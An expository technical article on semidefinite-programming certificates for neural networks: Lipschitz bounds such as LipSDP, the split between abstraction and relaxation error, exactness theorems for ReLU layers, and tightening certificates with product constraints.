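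The choice of slope limits also affects the bound. The same paper limits the slope of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to between 0 and 1. These limits are valid, but Pauli and colleagues point out that the slope never exceeds ¼. Using ¼ as the upper limit shrinks the LipSDP bound on a Lipschitz constant by a factor of 4 for every hidden layer, because the limit multiplies each layer's weights.

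### Constraints fitted to samples

Khalife and colleagues search for better constraints by computer. They divide the input range into overlapping pieces and, for each piece, sample points on the curve and points away from it. They then solve a small optimisation problem to find the six coefficients of a quadratic function that should be positive at the points on the curve and negative at the others. The problem allows some violations but penalises them.

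A function that is nonnegative at thousands of samples may still be negative between them, so every candidate needs a proof. The proof is a sum-of-squares (SOS) certificate, which works like the S-procedure except that the multipliers may be SOS polynomials instead of constants. Since tanh is not a polynomial, Khalife and colleagues divide the range from −20 to 20 into ten intervals. They approximate tanh by a constant on the two outermost intervals and by a polynomial of degree seven on each of the other eight. Around each approximation they take a band wide enough to contain tanh, and they prove that the candidate is nonnegative on that band.

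They generated four constraints on the left half of the curve and obtained four more by symmetry. Together with 1 − y² ≥ 0, this makes nine constraints per neuron. For comparison, they ran the same semidefinite program with only the sector constraint and 1 − y² ≥ 0, which they call the generic constraints. The test covered 27 network sizes, with 100 random networks of each size and all inputs between −1 and 1. The generic constraints gave output intervals that were 38.7% to 94.8% wider. Eight of the sizes show the cost as well:

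| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Extra width, generic | Time, generic | Time, nine constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 72.4% | 0.36 s | 0.59 s |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 94.7% | 0.65 s | 3.66 s |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | 87.7% | 1.28 s | 10.82 s |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | 87.7% | 14.6 s | 300.8 s |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | 38.7% | 0.43 s | 1.65 s |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 93.3% | 0.84 s | 6.29 s |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | 73.0% | 2.55 s | 17.67 s |
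| 40 | 6 | 64 | 84.4% | 17.6 s | 378.0 s |

These figures compare certified bounds, which include both the abstraction error and the error of the S-procedure. The nine constraints describe the curve more closely, but the single tanh neuron shows that the two errors can change by different amounts and even in opposite directions. Separating them would require solving the nonconvex quadratic problem for both lists of constraints.

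Considerable error also remains. Khalife and colleagues ran α-CROWN, a tool that encloses each activation function between straight lines and optimises those lines. On networks with ten inputs and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, its intervals were on average 24.5% narrower than those from the nine constraints. Since α-CROWN's intervals are also valid, about a quarter of the width from the nine constraints must be error. With 64 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were wider.

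### Pooling constraints moves the error

The division into two errors depends on how one lists the constraints. The six-neuron network from the discussion of absolute values outputs |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x| on the unit disc. Its true maximum is 2, and its certified bound is 3/√2, or about 2.121. The best certificate uses only the disc constraint and the inequality y(z − y) ≥ 0 for each neuron. Each of these inequalities places y between 0 and z, so the two neurons with pre-activations wᵢ·x and −wᵢ·x add up to at most |wᵢ·x|. The constraint-set value for these constraints alone is therefore 2, and the whole gap is relaxation error.

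Now replace the six inequalities by their sum, so that only the total of the six products has to be nonnegative. The best certificate gave all six the same multiplier, √2, so it still works and the certified bound is still 2.121. But the constraint-set value rises. Let x = w₁, and let the three pairs of neurons return

(0.854, −0.146), (0.604, 0.104) and (0.104, 0.604).

The products for the first pair are ⅛ each and the other four are −1/16 each, so all six add up to 0. The outputs add up to 2.121. A single point now achieves what previously required a mixture of points, and the whole gap is now abstraction error.

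| Constraints besides the disc | True value | Constraint-set value | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate products | 2 | 2 | 2.121 |
| Their sum | 2 | 2.121 | 2.121 |
| Their sum, plus y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each neuron | 2 | 2 | 2.121 |

The last row shows that the division between the two errors is sensitive to which constraints are listed. The linear constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z make every product at most 0, so the sum can be nonnegative only if all six products are 0. One pooled constraint then describes all six neurons exactly. The linear constraints have multiplier 0 in the best certificate, but listing them still turns the abstraction error back into relaxation error.

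One can always move the error this way if some multipliers attain the certified bound. Take those multipliers λᵢ and replace the whole list by the single constraint

λ₁g₁(v) + … + λₘgₘ(v) ≥ 0.

The old certificate works for this constraint with multiplier 1. Any better certificate for this constraint would also be a better one for the original list, so the certified bound does not change. By the S-lemma, the S-procedure is exact for a single constraint if some point satisfies it strictly. The constraint-set value then equals the certified bound, and the relaxation error is 0 although the bound has not improved, so a relaxation error of 0 does not show that a bound is good.

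The division still helps in deciding how to improve a given list of constraints. Adding constraints that the list already implies can reduce relaxation error, as y(1 − x) ≥ 0 did for the ReLU on −9 ≤ x ≤ 1. Reducing abstraction error requires new facts about the activation function or the network, which implied constraints don't provide.

Pooling can also save time. LipSDP-Layer, a variant of LipSDP, uses a single multiplier for all the slope constraints in a layer. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues on a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, it took 473 seconds, while LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one multiplier per neuron, took 735 seconds. The pooled bound is worse unless the best multipliers within each layer happen to be equal.

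### The formal Lipschitz constant

For Lipschitz bounds, the constraint-set value has a simple meaning of its own. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, where neuron i has input weights wᵢ and output weight uᵢ. LipSDP's constraint Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0 holds exactly when Δyᵢ = sᵢΔzᵢ for some slope sᵢ between 0 and 1. The change in output is then

Δf = (s₁u₁w₁ + … + sₙuₙwₙ) · Δx.

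The constraint-set value is the maximum length of the vector in brackets when each slope can be chosen freely. Wang and colleagues call this the formal Lipschitz constant. It is at least as large as the true constant because each input determines all the slopes together, and some combinations of slopes may not arise from any input.

| Network | True constant | Formal constant | LipSDP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
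| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x) − max(0, −x) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| max(0, x + 1) − max(0, 1 − x) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The six-neuron network | 2 | 2 | 2.121 |

The network in the second row returns x, but its formal constant is 2 because both slopes could be 1 if they were independent. They are not independent, since one neuron is on for positive x and the other for negative x. The third network has the same weights but different biases. Both of its neurons are on between −1 and 1, so its slope there is 2. LipSDP does not use the biases, so it gives both networks the same bound, which must be at least 2 to be valid for the third. The error for the second network is therefore entirely abstraction error, while the six-neuron network has only relaxation error.

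### Why LipSDP is within √(π/2) of the formal constant

Wang and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer, the semidefinite bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.253, times the formal constant. The length of a vector is a convex function of the slopes, so it is greatest when every slope is 0 or 1. One can then write sᵢ = (1 + εᵢ)/2, where each εᵢ is 1 or −1, and replace the 1 by another sign ε₀. This does not change the maximum, since reversing all the signs only reverses the vector. The formal constant is therefore half the greatest length of

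(ε₀ + ε₁)u₁w₁ + … + (ε₀ + εₙ)uₙwₙ.

The squared length is a quadratic form in the signs with a positive semidefinite matrix. Nesterov proved that the semidefinite bound on the maximum of such a form over signs is at most π/2 times that maximum. Taking square roots shows that the bound on the length is at most √(π/2) times the maximum length.

This argument applies to the semidefinite program for the signs, and LipSDP comes from a different quadratic problem. Two descriptions of the same problem can have different semidefinite bounds, but here the bounds agree, as one can check with vectors. In the relaxation that is dual to LipSDP, the coordinates of Δx become vectors whose squared lengths add up to 1, and each pre-activation difference becomes a vector Zᵢ. The slope constraint places the neuron's vector in the ball that has the segment from the origin to Zᵢ as a diameter. Its greatest extent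 in the direction of a unit vector g is ½(g·Zᵢ + ‖Zᵢ‖), and its greatest extent in the opposite direction is ½(‖Zᵢ‖ − g·Zᵢ). The LipSDP bound is therefore the maximum of

½ Σ (uᵢ g·Zᵢ + |uᵢ| ‖Zᵢ‖).

In the program for the signs, each sign becomes a unit vector eᵢ, and the bound is half the greatest length of the matrix Σ uᵢwᵢ(e₀ + eᵢ)ᵀ, where a matrix's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This length is the matrix's largest dot product with a matrix P of length 1. If Zᵢ = Pᵀwᵢ, the dot product is Σ uᵢ Zᵢ·(e₀ + eᵢ). It is largest when each eᵢ points along Zᵢ if uᵢ is positive and against Zᵢ if uᵢ is negative. Setting g = e₀ then gives the same expression as before, and the rows of P satisfy the same condition as the vectors for Δx.

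No polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP. The proof uses networks in which every neuron has a partner with negated input weights and all output weights are 1. Each pair contributes (sᵢ − sᵢ′)wᵢ, where the difference of slopes can be anything from −1 to 1. The formal constant is therefore the greatest length of ±w₁ ± … ± w_K, which equals the maximum of |w₁·x| + … + |w_K·x| on the unit ball. Finding this maximum is the little Grothendieck problem, which Briët and colleagues proved hard to approximate. The sum is also the network's output, which rises from 0 at the origin to the maximum at distance 1, so the true Lipschitz constant equals the formal one and is equally hard to approximate.

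### Measuring both errors on trained networks

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues on handwritten digits, checking every combination of slopes gives the formal constant, and the random inputs give a lower bound on the true constant. These are the results for changes of limited Euclidean length:

| Hidden neurons | Steepest sampled slope | Formal constant | LipSDP bound | Product of matrix norms |
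|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 | 11.035 |
| 16 | 8.795 | 8.799 | 8.801 | 13.936 |
| 64 | 11.901 | unknown | 12.573 | 22.501 |
| 128 | 13.030 | unknown | 15.205 | 30.972 |
| 256 | 14.610 | unknown | 18.590 | 35.716 |

For 8 and 16 neurons, both errors are below 0.1%. Checking all combinations took about 5 seconds for 16 neurons and did not finish within 20 hours for 64, so for the larger networks one can only reason about how the gap divides between the two errors. For 256 neurons, the theorem implies that the formal constant is at least 18.590/1.253, or 14.83. That is more than the steepest sampled slope, so relaxation error can't explain the whole gap. The rest is due to either abstraction error or sampling that missed steeper slopes.

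The split between abstraction error and relaxation error is different when every pixel may change by the same amount. With 8 neurons, the steepest sampled slope and the formal constant are both 134.76, while the semidefinite bound is 142.19. The sampled and formal values also agree with 16 neurons. The abstraction error is therefore 0 to the reported precision in both cases, and the 5% to 6% by which the semidefinite bound exceeds the formal constant is all relaxation error.

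The experiments also confirm that LipSDP and the program for the signs give the same values, but LipSDP was much slower. For 256 neurons, it took 758 seconds, while the program for the signs took 4 seconds.

For deeper networks, the formal constant still allows each neuron's slope to vary independently, but computing it is no longer a quadratic problem in the signs, so the proof no longer applies. With pixelwise changes, the ratio of the bound to the steepest sampled slope was 1.7 for a three-layer network and 4.4 for a seven-layer one. Wang and colleagues leave open how far the formal constant exceeds the true one in such networks, and whether the semidefinite bound stays within any fixed factor of the formal constant.

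The original LipSDP experiments seem more encouraging about depth, but they give evidence only about the relaxation error. For networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues compared their bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. They treat this norm as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and concluded that the true constants are close to it. However, the norm is the rate of change when every slope is 1, which may not happen for any input. For the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the norm is 2, although the true constant is 1. The norm is a lower bound only on the formal constant, so a LipSDP bound close to it has a small relaxation error but may still have a large abstraction error.

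### False constraints

Everything so far assumes that the network satisfies the listed constraints. If it doesn't, the constraint-set value can be lower than the true value, and so can the certified bound. This happened with LipSDP-Network, the variant with multipliers for pairs of neurons. The tanh network with which Pauli and colleagues disproved it is

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The network's steepest slope is about 0.93, and its formal constant is 1. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gives the correct bound of 1. The false coupling constraint lowers the constraint-set value, and therefore the certified bound, to 0.

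Fazlyab and colleagues misapply a correct lemma in their proof. The lemma covers two neurons with the same activation function φ, provided that φ(0) = 0 and the slopes of φ are limited. To apply it to changes in output, they replace φ with the shifted function φ(z + δ) − φ(z), which gives the change when the pre-activation moves from z to z + δ. This function is 0 at δ = 0 and has the same slope limits, but it depends on z. Two neurons with different pre-activations therefore have different shifted functions, and the lemma doesn't apply.

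A false constraint can lead to a proof of a false claim, while a loose bound can only leave a true claim unproved. With a smaller Lipschitz bound, a classifier's label is certified to stay the same under larger input changes. If the bound can be arbitrarily close to 0, the label is certified against changes of any size.

A bound can look accurate and still be invalid. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds almost coincided with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and took this as a sign of accuracy. Sampling is a better check, since a single sampled slope above the bound proves the bound invalid, but finding no such slope doesn't prove it valid. Wang and colleagues took the hardness result as a theoretical warning, because a valid polynomial-time method that always improved on the factor √(π/2) would imply P = NP. This is only a hint, since a valid method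 could still beat that factor on many networks.

Later methods, such as the one in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), avoid the problem by using one multiplier per neuron. Valid coupling constraints for changes do exist. Those from *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) lowered the bound for a small network from 1.2528 to 1.1817, which equals the steepest slope among ten million sampled pairs of inputs.

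Even LipSDP's constraint for a single neuron is false for some activation functions. MaxMin, for example, takes two pre-activations and returns the larger one first. If the pre-activations change from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the outputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The first neuron then has Δz = 0 and Δy = 1, so Δy(Δz − Δy) is −1, but the constraint requires it to be nonnegative. Functions like this need their own constraints, which are the subject of *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024).

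## Which networks get exact certificates, and what depth does

The three ReLU constraints describe a neuron exactly, so the certified bound for a ReLU network is exact whenever the S-procedure is lossless. The general conditions for losslessness, such as those in Polyak's theorem, rarely hold for networks. Several theorems establish exactness for particular kinds of network, but nearly all of them concern a single layer.

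### Neurons with separate inputs

The vector picture showed that the certified bound for one neuron on −a ≤ x ≤ 1 is exact up to a = 3. More generally, let the pre-activation z of y = max(0, z) lie between l < 0 and u > 0. The multipliers 1/(u − l) and 1/u then give

u − y = (z − l)(u − z)/(u − l) + y(z − y)/u + s²/(u − l) − st/u + t²/u,

where s = u − z and t = u − y. By the two-row test, the last three terms are never negative exactly when l ≥ −3u. The exactness theorem of Azuma and colleagues assumes the stricter midpoint condition, which here means l ≥ −u.

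A neuron with many inputs is no harder to certify. On a box or an ellipsoid, its pre-activation still covers an interval [l, u], and the relaxation allows the same pre-activation vectors as for a single input with that interval. The certified bound on y therefore depends only on l and u.

Suppose each neuron in a layer has its own input, so that the weight matrix is diagonal, and the inputs range over a box. The neurons are then independent, and the certificate for the output is a weighted sum of one-neuron certificates. A neuron with a negative output weight never loosens the bound, because y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z already give its exact minimum. After we remove the neurons that never switch, the bound is exact if l ≥ −3u for every neuron with a positive output weight. Azuma and colleagues also prove exactness for such layers. Their proof uses the midpoint condition, but it is missing from the theorem's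 statement. Some such condition is necessary, because the certified bound for the sum of n neurons on the interval from −9 to 1 is 9n/16 too high.

### A layer over a ball

A ball constrains the inputs jointly even if each neuron has its own input, because a large value of one input limits how large the others can be. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved exactness for this case in *SDP-CROWN* when the ball is centred at zero. They wanted to improve bound propagation, a family of fast methods, including α-CROWN, that pass linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

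Let neuron i return yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ), and suppose that x lies within distance r of the origin. For output weights cᵢ and any choice of slopes gᵢ, we want the smallest offset h for which

c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ ≤ g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ + h

holds on the whole ball. Neuron i adds (cᵢ − gᵢ)xᵢ to the difference between the two sums if xᵢ is positive and gᵢ|xᵢ| if it is negative. With the better sign, it adds mᵢ|xᵢ|, where mᵢ is the largest of cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. On the ball, the sum of the mᵢ|xᵢ| is at most r times the length of the vector m, and some x attains this value. The best offset is therefore r‖m‖, and the semidefinite relaxation gives exactly the same number.

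For two neurons on the unit disc with all weights 1 and slopes ½, the offset is 1/√2, and the certificate is

½(x₁ + x₂) + 1/√2 − y₁ − y₂ = (1/(2√2))(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + √2 [y₁(x₁ − y₁) + y₂(x₂ − y₂)] + (1/(2√2)) Σ (2yᵢ − xᵢ − 1/√2)².

Ordinary bound propagation first replaces the disc with the square around it and uses the chord y ≤ ½(x + 1) for each neuron, so its offset is 1. The resulting linear function has a maximum of about 1.71 over the disc, while the other linear function has a maximum of √2, which is the true maximum of y₁ + y₂.

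In n dimensions, the box-based offset is r times the sum of the mᵢ, while the ball-based offset is r times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ball-based offset can be smaller by a factor of up to √n, and the factor reaches √n when all the mᵢ are equal, because the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

The theorem applies only to balls centred at zero. For example, the relaxation is loose on the interval from −9 to 1, which is a one-dimensional ball centred at −4. Chiu and colleagues' bound remains valid for other centres and adds only one multiplier per layer, but they have no exactness result for those centres.

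Azuma and colleagues also state a much broader theorem, that the certificate is exact for one layer of any width over an ellipsoid. This can't be right as stated, because the six-neuron network on the unit disc has one layer and a maximum of 2, but its certified bound is 2.121. The proof treats certain coefficients as fixed although they depend on the variables. If the theorem held, solving a semidefinite program would also solve the little Grothendieck problem, and P would equal NP. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that the relaxation is not tight even for single-layer networks. A follow-up paper from 2026 still lists the ellipsoid among the proved cases but uses it only for a single neuron, where the interval argument above applies.

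### Pairs of neurons that share inputs

That follow-up is by Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*. It allows neurons to share inputs, but only in pairs. After removing the neurons that never switch, they draw a graph with a node for each remaining neuron and an edge between any two that share an input. Each node may have at most one edge, which makes the graph a matching.

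Their certificates are sum-of-squares certificates, the kind that Khalife and colleagues used for tanh. At level k of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, terms in the identity can have degree up to 2k, and the multiplier of an equation can be any polynomial within that limit. The theorem concerns the second level, where terms can have degree up to four.

A single neuron shows what the second level adds. Let a = (y − z)/(−l) and b = y/u, so that a is positive only when the neuron is off and b only when it is on. Since ab = 0,

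1 − a − b = (1 − a − b)² + a(1 − a)² + b(1 − b)² + a²(z − l)/(−l) + b²(u − z)/u.

Every term on the right is nonnegative, and 1 − a − b ≥ 0 is the chord inequality y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The second level therefore proves y ≤ u for every interval, including [−9, 1].

For a pair of neurons that share inputs, the theorem has three conditions:

- The shared inputs affect both neurons through the same weighted sum t, though each neuron may scale t differently.
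- Whatever the value of t, each neuron's private inputs can still switch it on and off.
- The claim may contain input terms, which come from neurons that are always on, but only through t and the weighted sums of private inputs that the two neurons already use.

The proof rescales t to run from −1 to 1 and takes the convex hull of the pair's possible states. At a fixed t the two neurons are independent. Any state of a neuron at an intermediate t is a mixture of two states with the same on/off status, one at t = −1 and one at t = 1. The second condition guarantees that both states exist. The mixing weights depend only on t, so they are the same for both neurons. A point therefore lies in the pair's hull exactly when each neuron's coordinates, together with t, lie in that neuron's own hull. Farkas's lemma then splits any valid bound for the pair into one linear inequality per neuron, and each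 inequality needs only a one-neuron certificate.

The weak point is the source of those certificates. Azuma and colleagues take them from their earlier work, but they need one for every linear inequality that a neuron satisfies, including those that involve t. The 2025 theorems only bound outputs and assume the midpoint condition, so this step may need a separate argument.

In their example, four inputs range from −1 to 1, and the neurons have the pre-activations ½x₁ + x₂, −½x₁ + x₃, x₄ and x₂ + 2. The output is y₁ + 2y₂ − y₃ + y₄, and its maximum is 6.5, at the input (−1, 1, 1, −1). The first two neurons share x₁, the third shares no input with them, and the fourth is always on. A solver found a second-level certificate for the first two neurons, with an error of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in any coefficient. With constant multipliers, the vector picture gives a certified bound of about 6.509, slightly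 above the maximum, even after y₄ is replaced by x₂ + 2.

The second condition requires the private inputs to move a neuron's pre-activation over a wider range than the shared inputs do. Two neurons without private inputs never satisfy it, which excludes even the pair that computes |x|. In a fully connected layer, all neurons normally share all inputs, so the theorem covers such a layer only if at most one neuron can switch. Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases where a neuron shares inputs with several others, or where a pair shares more than one weighted sum.

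### The nearest input with a given output

Zhang asked for the smallest change to an input x₀ that produces an unwanted output, instead of fixing the set of inputs and bounding the output. A certificate proves a lower bound on the size of that change. For a classifier, the unwanted outputs are those that rank a wrong class above the right one, and they form a half-space. The relaxation is usually loose for this problem, so Zhang studied a version in which the last layer's output has to lie within distance r of a chosen target y₀. The two versions are related because a half-space is the limit of balls of increasing radius.

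With one neuron and the target y₀ = 1, the problem is to minimise |x − x₀| subject to |max(0, x) − 1| ≤ r. In the vector picture, the output vector Y lies in a cap of the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the input vector X. A suitable Y within distance r of the vertical unit vector e exists if this ball comes close enough to e, which means that

‖X − 2e‖ − ‖X‖ ≤ 2r.

Points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a branch of a hyperbola. For r < 1, the branch here curves around the origin, opens downwards and has its tip at height 1 − r. The vector X must stay outside this branch. X's height also has an upper limit, which matters only for large x₀. The certified distance is the distance from x₀e to the nearest allowed X.

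If x₀ is only a little below the tip, the nearest point is the tip itself, which lies on the vertical axis, so the certificate is exact. If x₀ is far below, a point on the side of the hyperbola is nearer, so X leans away from the vertical axis and the certificate is too weak. The nearest point moves off the tip once the distance from x₀ to the tip exceeds the hyperbola's radius of curvature there, (1 − r²)/r. For negative x₀, the certificate is therefore too weak when r lies between 1/(1 + |x₀|) and 1. It is exact for smaller r, and for r ≥ 1 the answer is 0 because x₀ already gives an acceptable output.

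For x₀ = −3 and r = ½, the nearest acceptable input is ½, at a distance of 3.5. The best certificate is

(x + 3)² − 45/4 = 15(¼ − (y − 1)²) + 10y(x − y) + (x − 5y + 3)²,

which proves a distance of only √(45/4), or about 3.354.

A layer of neurons leads to several hyperbolas at once, one for each neuron, and Zhang could then prove only a sufficient condition. Let W be the weight matrix, let m be the smallest entry of the target, and let κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, where the last norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The relaxation is tight if

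r < m/(2(1 + κ))

and no entry of Wx₀ − y₀ exceeds m²/(2rκ) in size. It is also tight in the trivial case where x₀ already produces an acceptable output.

Since κ is always at least 1, the radius has to be less than a quarter of the smallest target entry. Every neuron is then on at every acceptable input, so the original problem is convex, with no on-off pattern to search for. The theorem shows that the relaxation of this problem is exact when x₀ is close enough. It also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs.

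### A second layer that changes nothing

To explain why depth hurts, Zhang used the network max(0, max(0, x)). The outer ReLU doesn't change the function, because the inner one never returns a negative number, but it does change the relaxation. With one ReLU, the neuron's output vector has to lie in a ball around the target. With two, the outer output has to lie in the ball, but the inner output only has to stay outside a hyperbola.

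The difference can be enormous. These are the certified distances for y₀ = 1 and r = ½:

| x₀ | True distance | One ReLU | Two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.232 |
| −3 | 3.5 | 3.354 | 1.5 |
| −10 | 10.5 | 9.487 | 1.5 |
| −100 | 100.5 | 87.464 | 1.5 |

From x₀ = −3 on, the bound for two ReLUs stops growing altogether. For x₀ = −3, with w for the inner output, the best certificate is

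(x + 3)² − 9/4 = 15(¼ − (y − 1)²) + 10y(w − y) + 2w(x − w) + (x − w + 3)² + (w − 5y + 3)².

The geometry explains the plateau. Every vector in the ball of radius ½ around e is within 30° of the vertical. The region outside the hyperbola also contains horizontal vectors of length at least 1.5. Let the inner output V be a horizontal vector of length 1.5. The inner ReLU's equation requires V·X = ‖V‖², which does not depend on X's height because V is horizontal. So X can stay at height x₀, however low, and move sideways by 1.5.

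For general r < 1, the certificate is exact for one ReLU as long as |x₀| ≤ (1 − r)/r, but for two ReLUs only if |x₀| ≤ (1 − r)/(1 + r). The first limit grows without bound as r shrinks, while the second stays below 1. A tighter target (smaller r) can therefore make the one-layer certificate exact for any x₀, but it can't make the two-layer certificate exact when |x₀| ≥ 1.

The loss is avoidable on this network because interval arithmetic shows that the outer ReLU is always on and can be deleted. In an ordinary second layer, the constraints have the same geometry, but many neurons switch between on and off, so this shortcut isn't available for them.

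### Measurements on trained networks

Zhang tested these predictions in 2020 on MNIST digits with two networks. One had three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and took digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels. The other took full-size digits and had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. He truncated each network after one or more layers and solved 1,000 instances for each setting, over a range of radii. The starting point was one image, and the target was the truncated network's output for another. He counted an instance as tight if the largest eigenvalue of the solution matrix was more than 1,000 times the next one.

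For the convolutional network, the relaxation was tight in 100% of instances with one layer and in 0% with two or more. The fully connected network showed the same general pattern. With one layer, its relaxation most often failed to be tight at intermediate radii, as expected from the hyperbola. Each instance took between 5 minutes and an hour.

Zhang's theorem does not explain the success with one layer, and the relaxation evidently works for many single layers that no theorem covers. The first fully connected layer has 50 neurons for 49 inputs, and the first convolutional layer has several times as many neurons as inputs, so WWᵀ is not invertible in either case. A target computed from a real image also usually contains zeros, because some neurons are off, and then no positive radius satisfies the theorem's conditions.

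The 0% also needs some caution. For the convolutional network, Zhang used a faster algorithm that represents every number in the network with only two coordinates and searches for a local optimum. If the second coordinates are all zero, the solution is provably optimal. Otherwise, the relaxation may be loose or the search may have got stuck, though Zhang found that the search consistently succeeded when the relaxation was tight. A relaxation that misses the exact value even slightly also fails this test.

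An inexact certificate can still prove that a classifier's label is safe, and Chiu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 200 images per network and counted how many a method could certify against all changes up to a given Euclidean length. The number of images that withstand an attack is an upper limit on this count.

| Network | Limit from attack | Full semidefinite program | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Product of norms |
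|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 53% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 84% | too slow | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 50.5% | too slow | 46% | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | too slow | 63.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

On the fully connected network, the full semidefinite program certified 106 of the 108 images that survived the attack. It took about 18 minutes per image and used limits on the hidden neurons that linear programming had tightened. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image but certified only 65. Its linear bounds are exact for one layer over a ball around zero, but much of that advantage disappears when it chains them through several layers.

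On larger networks, SDP-CROWN is often the best method available. The large CIFAR-10 network has nine layers, about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights and biases. On this network, SDP-CROWN certified 127 of 200 images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN certified 5.

These results do not carry over to ordinary networks, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to have a small product of norms, which makes them far easier to certify. The retraining is also why multiplying the norms of the layers, the crudest method in the table, beats α-CROWN everywhere.

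### What the exact cases have in common

In all the proved cases, the neurons barely interact. On a box with diagonal weights they don't interact at all, and on a ball around zero they are linked only by the shared bound on the input's norm. The pairs in the 2026 theorem become independent once t is fixed. In Zhang's theorem for one layer, the neurons share inputs, but every acceptable input switches all of them on, so their on/off states don't vary.

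Interaction can depend on the choice of coordinates. The network |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| with perpendicular unit vectors has four neurons that each use both inputs, yet its certificate on the unit disc is exact. Rotating the disc turns the output into |x₁| + |x₂|, where each pair of neurons depends on only one input. Loss begins with three directions in the plane, where no rotation can separate the pairs.

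## Multiplying constraints together to tighten the certificate

The neuron y = max(0, x) on −9 ≤ x ≤ 1 has a certified bound of 25/16, although its output never exceeds 1. One extra constraint closes the gap. Since x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0, the product (1 − x)y is never negative, and

1 − y = (1 − x)y + y(x − y) + (1 − y)².

The first two terms on the right add up to y − y², and adding 1 − 2y + y² gives 1 − y. This certificate doesn't use the lower limit on x, so it also proves y ≤ 1 on −99 ≤ x ≤ 1, where the bound without the product is 12.76.

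The new constraint removes no points, because every point that satisfies x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0 satisfies it too. It helps because the S-procedure can only take weighted sums of constraints, and no weighted sum of the old ones yields the product. The mixture of (4, 4) and (−4, 0) behind the bound of 25/16 satisfies all the old constraints on average, but it violates the new one because its average of (1 − x)y is −75/16.

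The product of two linear inequalities is quadratic, so it fits into the same matrix inequality and costs only one more multiplier. How much it helps depends on the inequalities one multiplies. From u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, the S-procedure proves no lower bound on uv. Adding the product of u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 gives a bound of 0. If one works out beforehand that u ≥ 1 and v ≥ 1, the product of these two gives the exact bound:

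uv − 1 = (u − 1)(v − 1) + (u − 1) + (v − 1).

For a network, this means that tighter limits on the neurons also make the products stronger.

### Coupling neurons through their slopes

For ReLUs, DeepSDP's coupling constraint on the slope between two neurons' points is a product constraint in disguise. Let q = y − z, which equals max(0, −z), so that y is the positive part of the pre-activation and q the negative part. Both are nonnegative, and the ReLU equation says that yq = 0. For neurons i and j, the coupling constraint becomes

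(yᵢ − yⱼ)(qⱼ − qᵢ) = yᵢqⱼ + yⱼqᵢ ≥ 0,

since yᵢqᵢ and yⱼqⱼ are 0.

Each of the two products is nonnegative by itself, but the coupling constraint applies only to their sum. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) lists the two products separately when it translates DeepSDP into its notation, which makes DeepSDP look stronger than it is.

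In Zhang's network max(0, max(0, x)), with x₀ = −3 and outputs within ½ of 1 counted as acceptable, the nearest acceptable input is 3.5 away from x₀, but the certified distance is only 1.5. Let w be the inner neuron's output and y the outer neuron's. In the mixture that attains 1.5, the product y(w − x) averages 1.8 and w(y − w) averages −1.8. These averages sum to 0, so the mixture satisfies the coupling constraint and the certified distance stays at 1.5.

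Requiring w(y − w) ≥ 0 separately excludes this mixture. Adding it to the outer neuron's equation y(w − y) = 0 gives −(w − y)² ≥ 0, which forces w and y to be equal. The outer ReLU then drops out of the problem, and the certified distance rises to 3.354, the value for a single ReLU. One more product closes the remaining gap. An acceptable output is at least ½, so (y − ½)(y − x) ≥ 0, and

x − ½ = 2(y − ½)(y − x) + 2y(x − y) + (y − ½).

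Every acceptable input is therefore at least ½, which is 3.5 away from −3.

Slope coupling helps on some networks. Fazlyab and colleagues enclosed the outputs of random networks with two inputs and ten neurons per layer in six-sided polygons. Coupling the neurons made the polygons tighter, especially for deep networks. The benefit came from pairs in different layers, since coupling neurons within the same layer made no difference in their experiments. Most pairs were redundant, but the researchers could not tell in advance which ones would matter.

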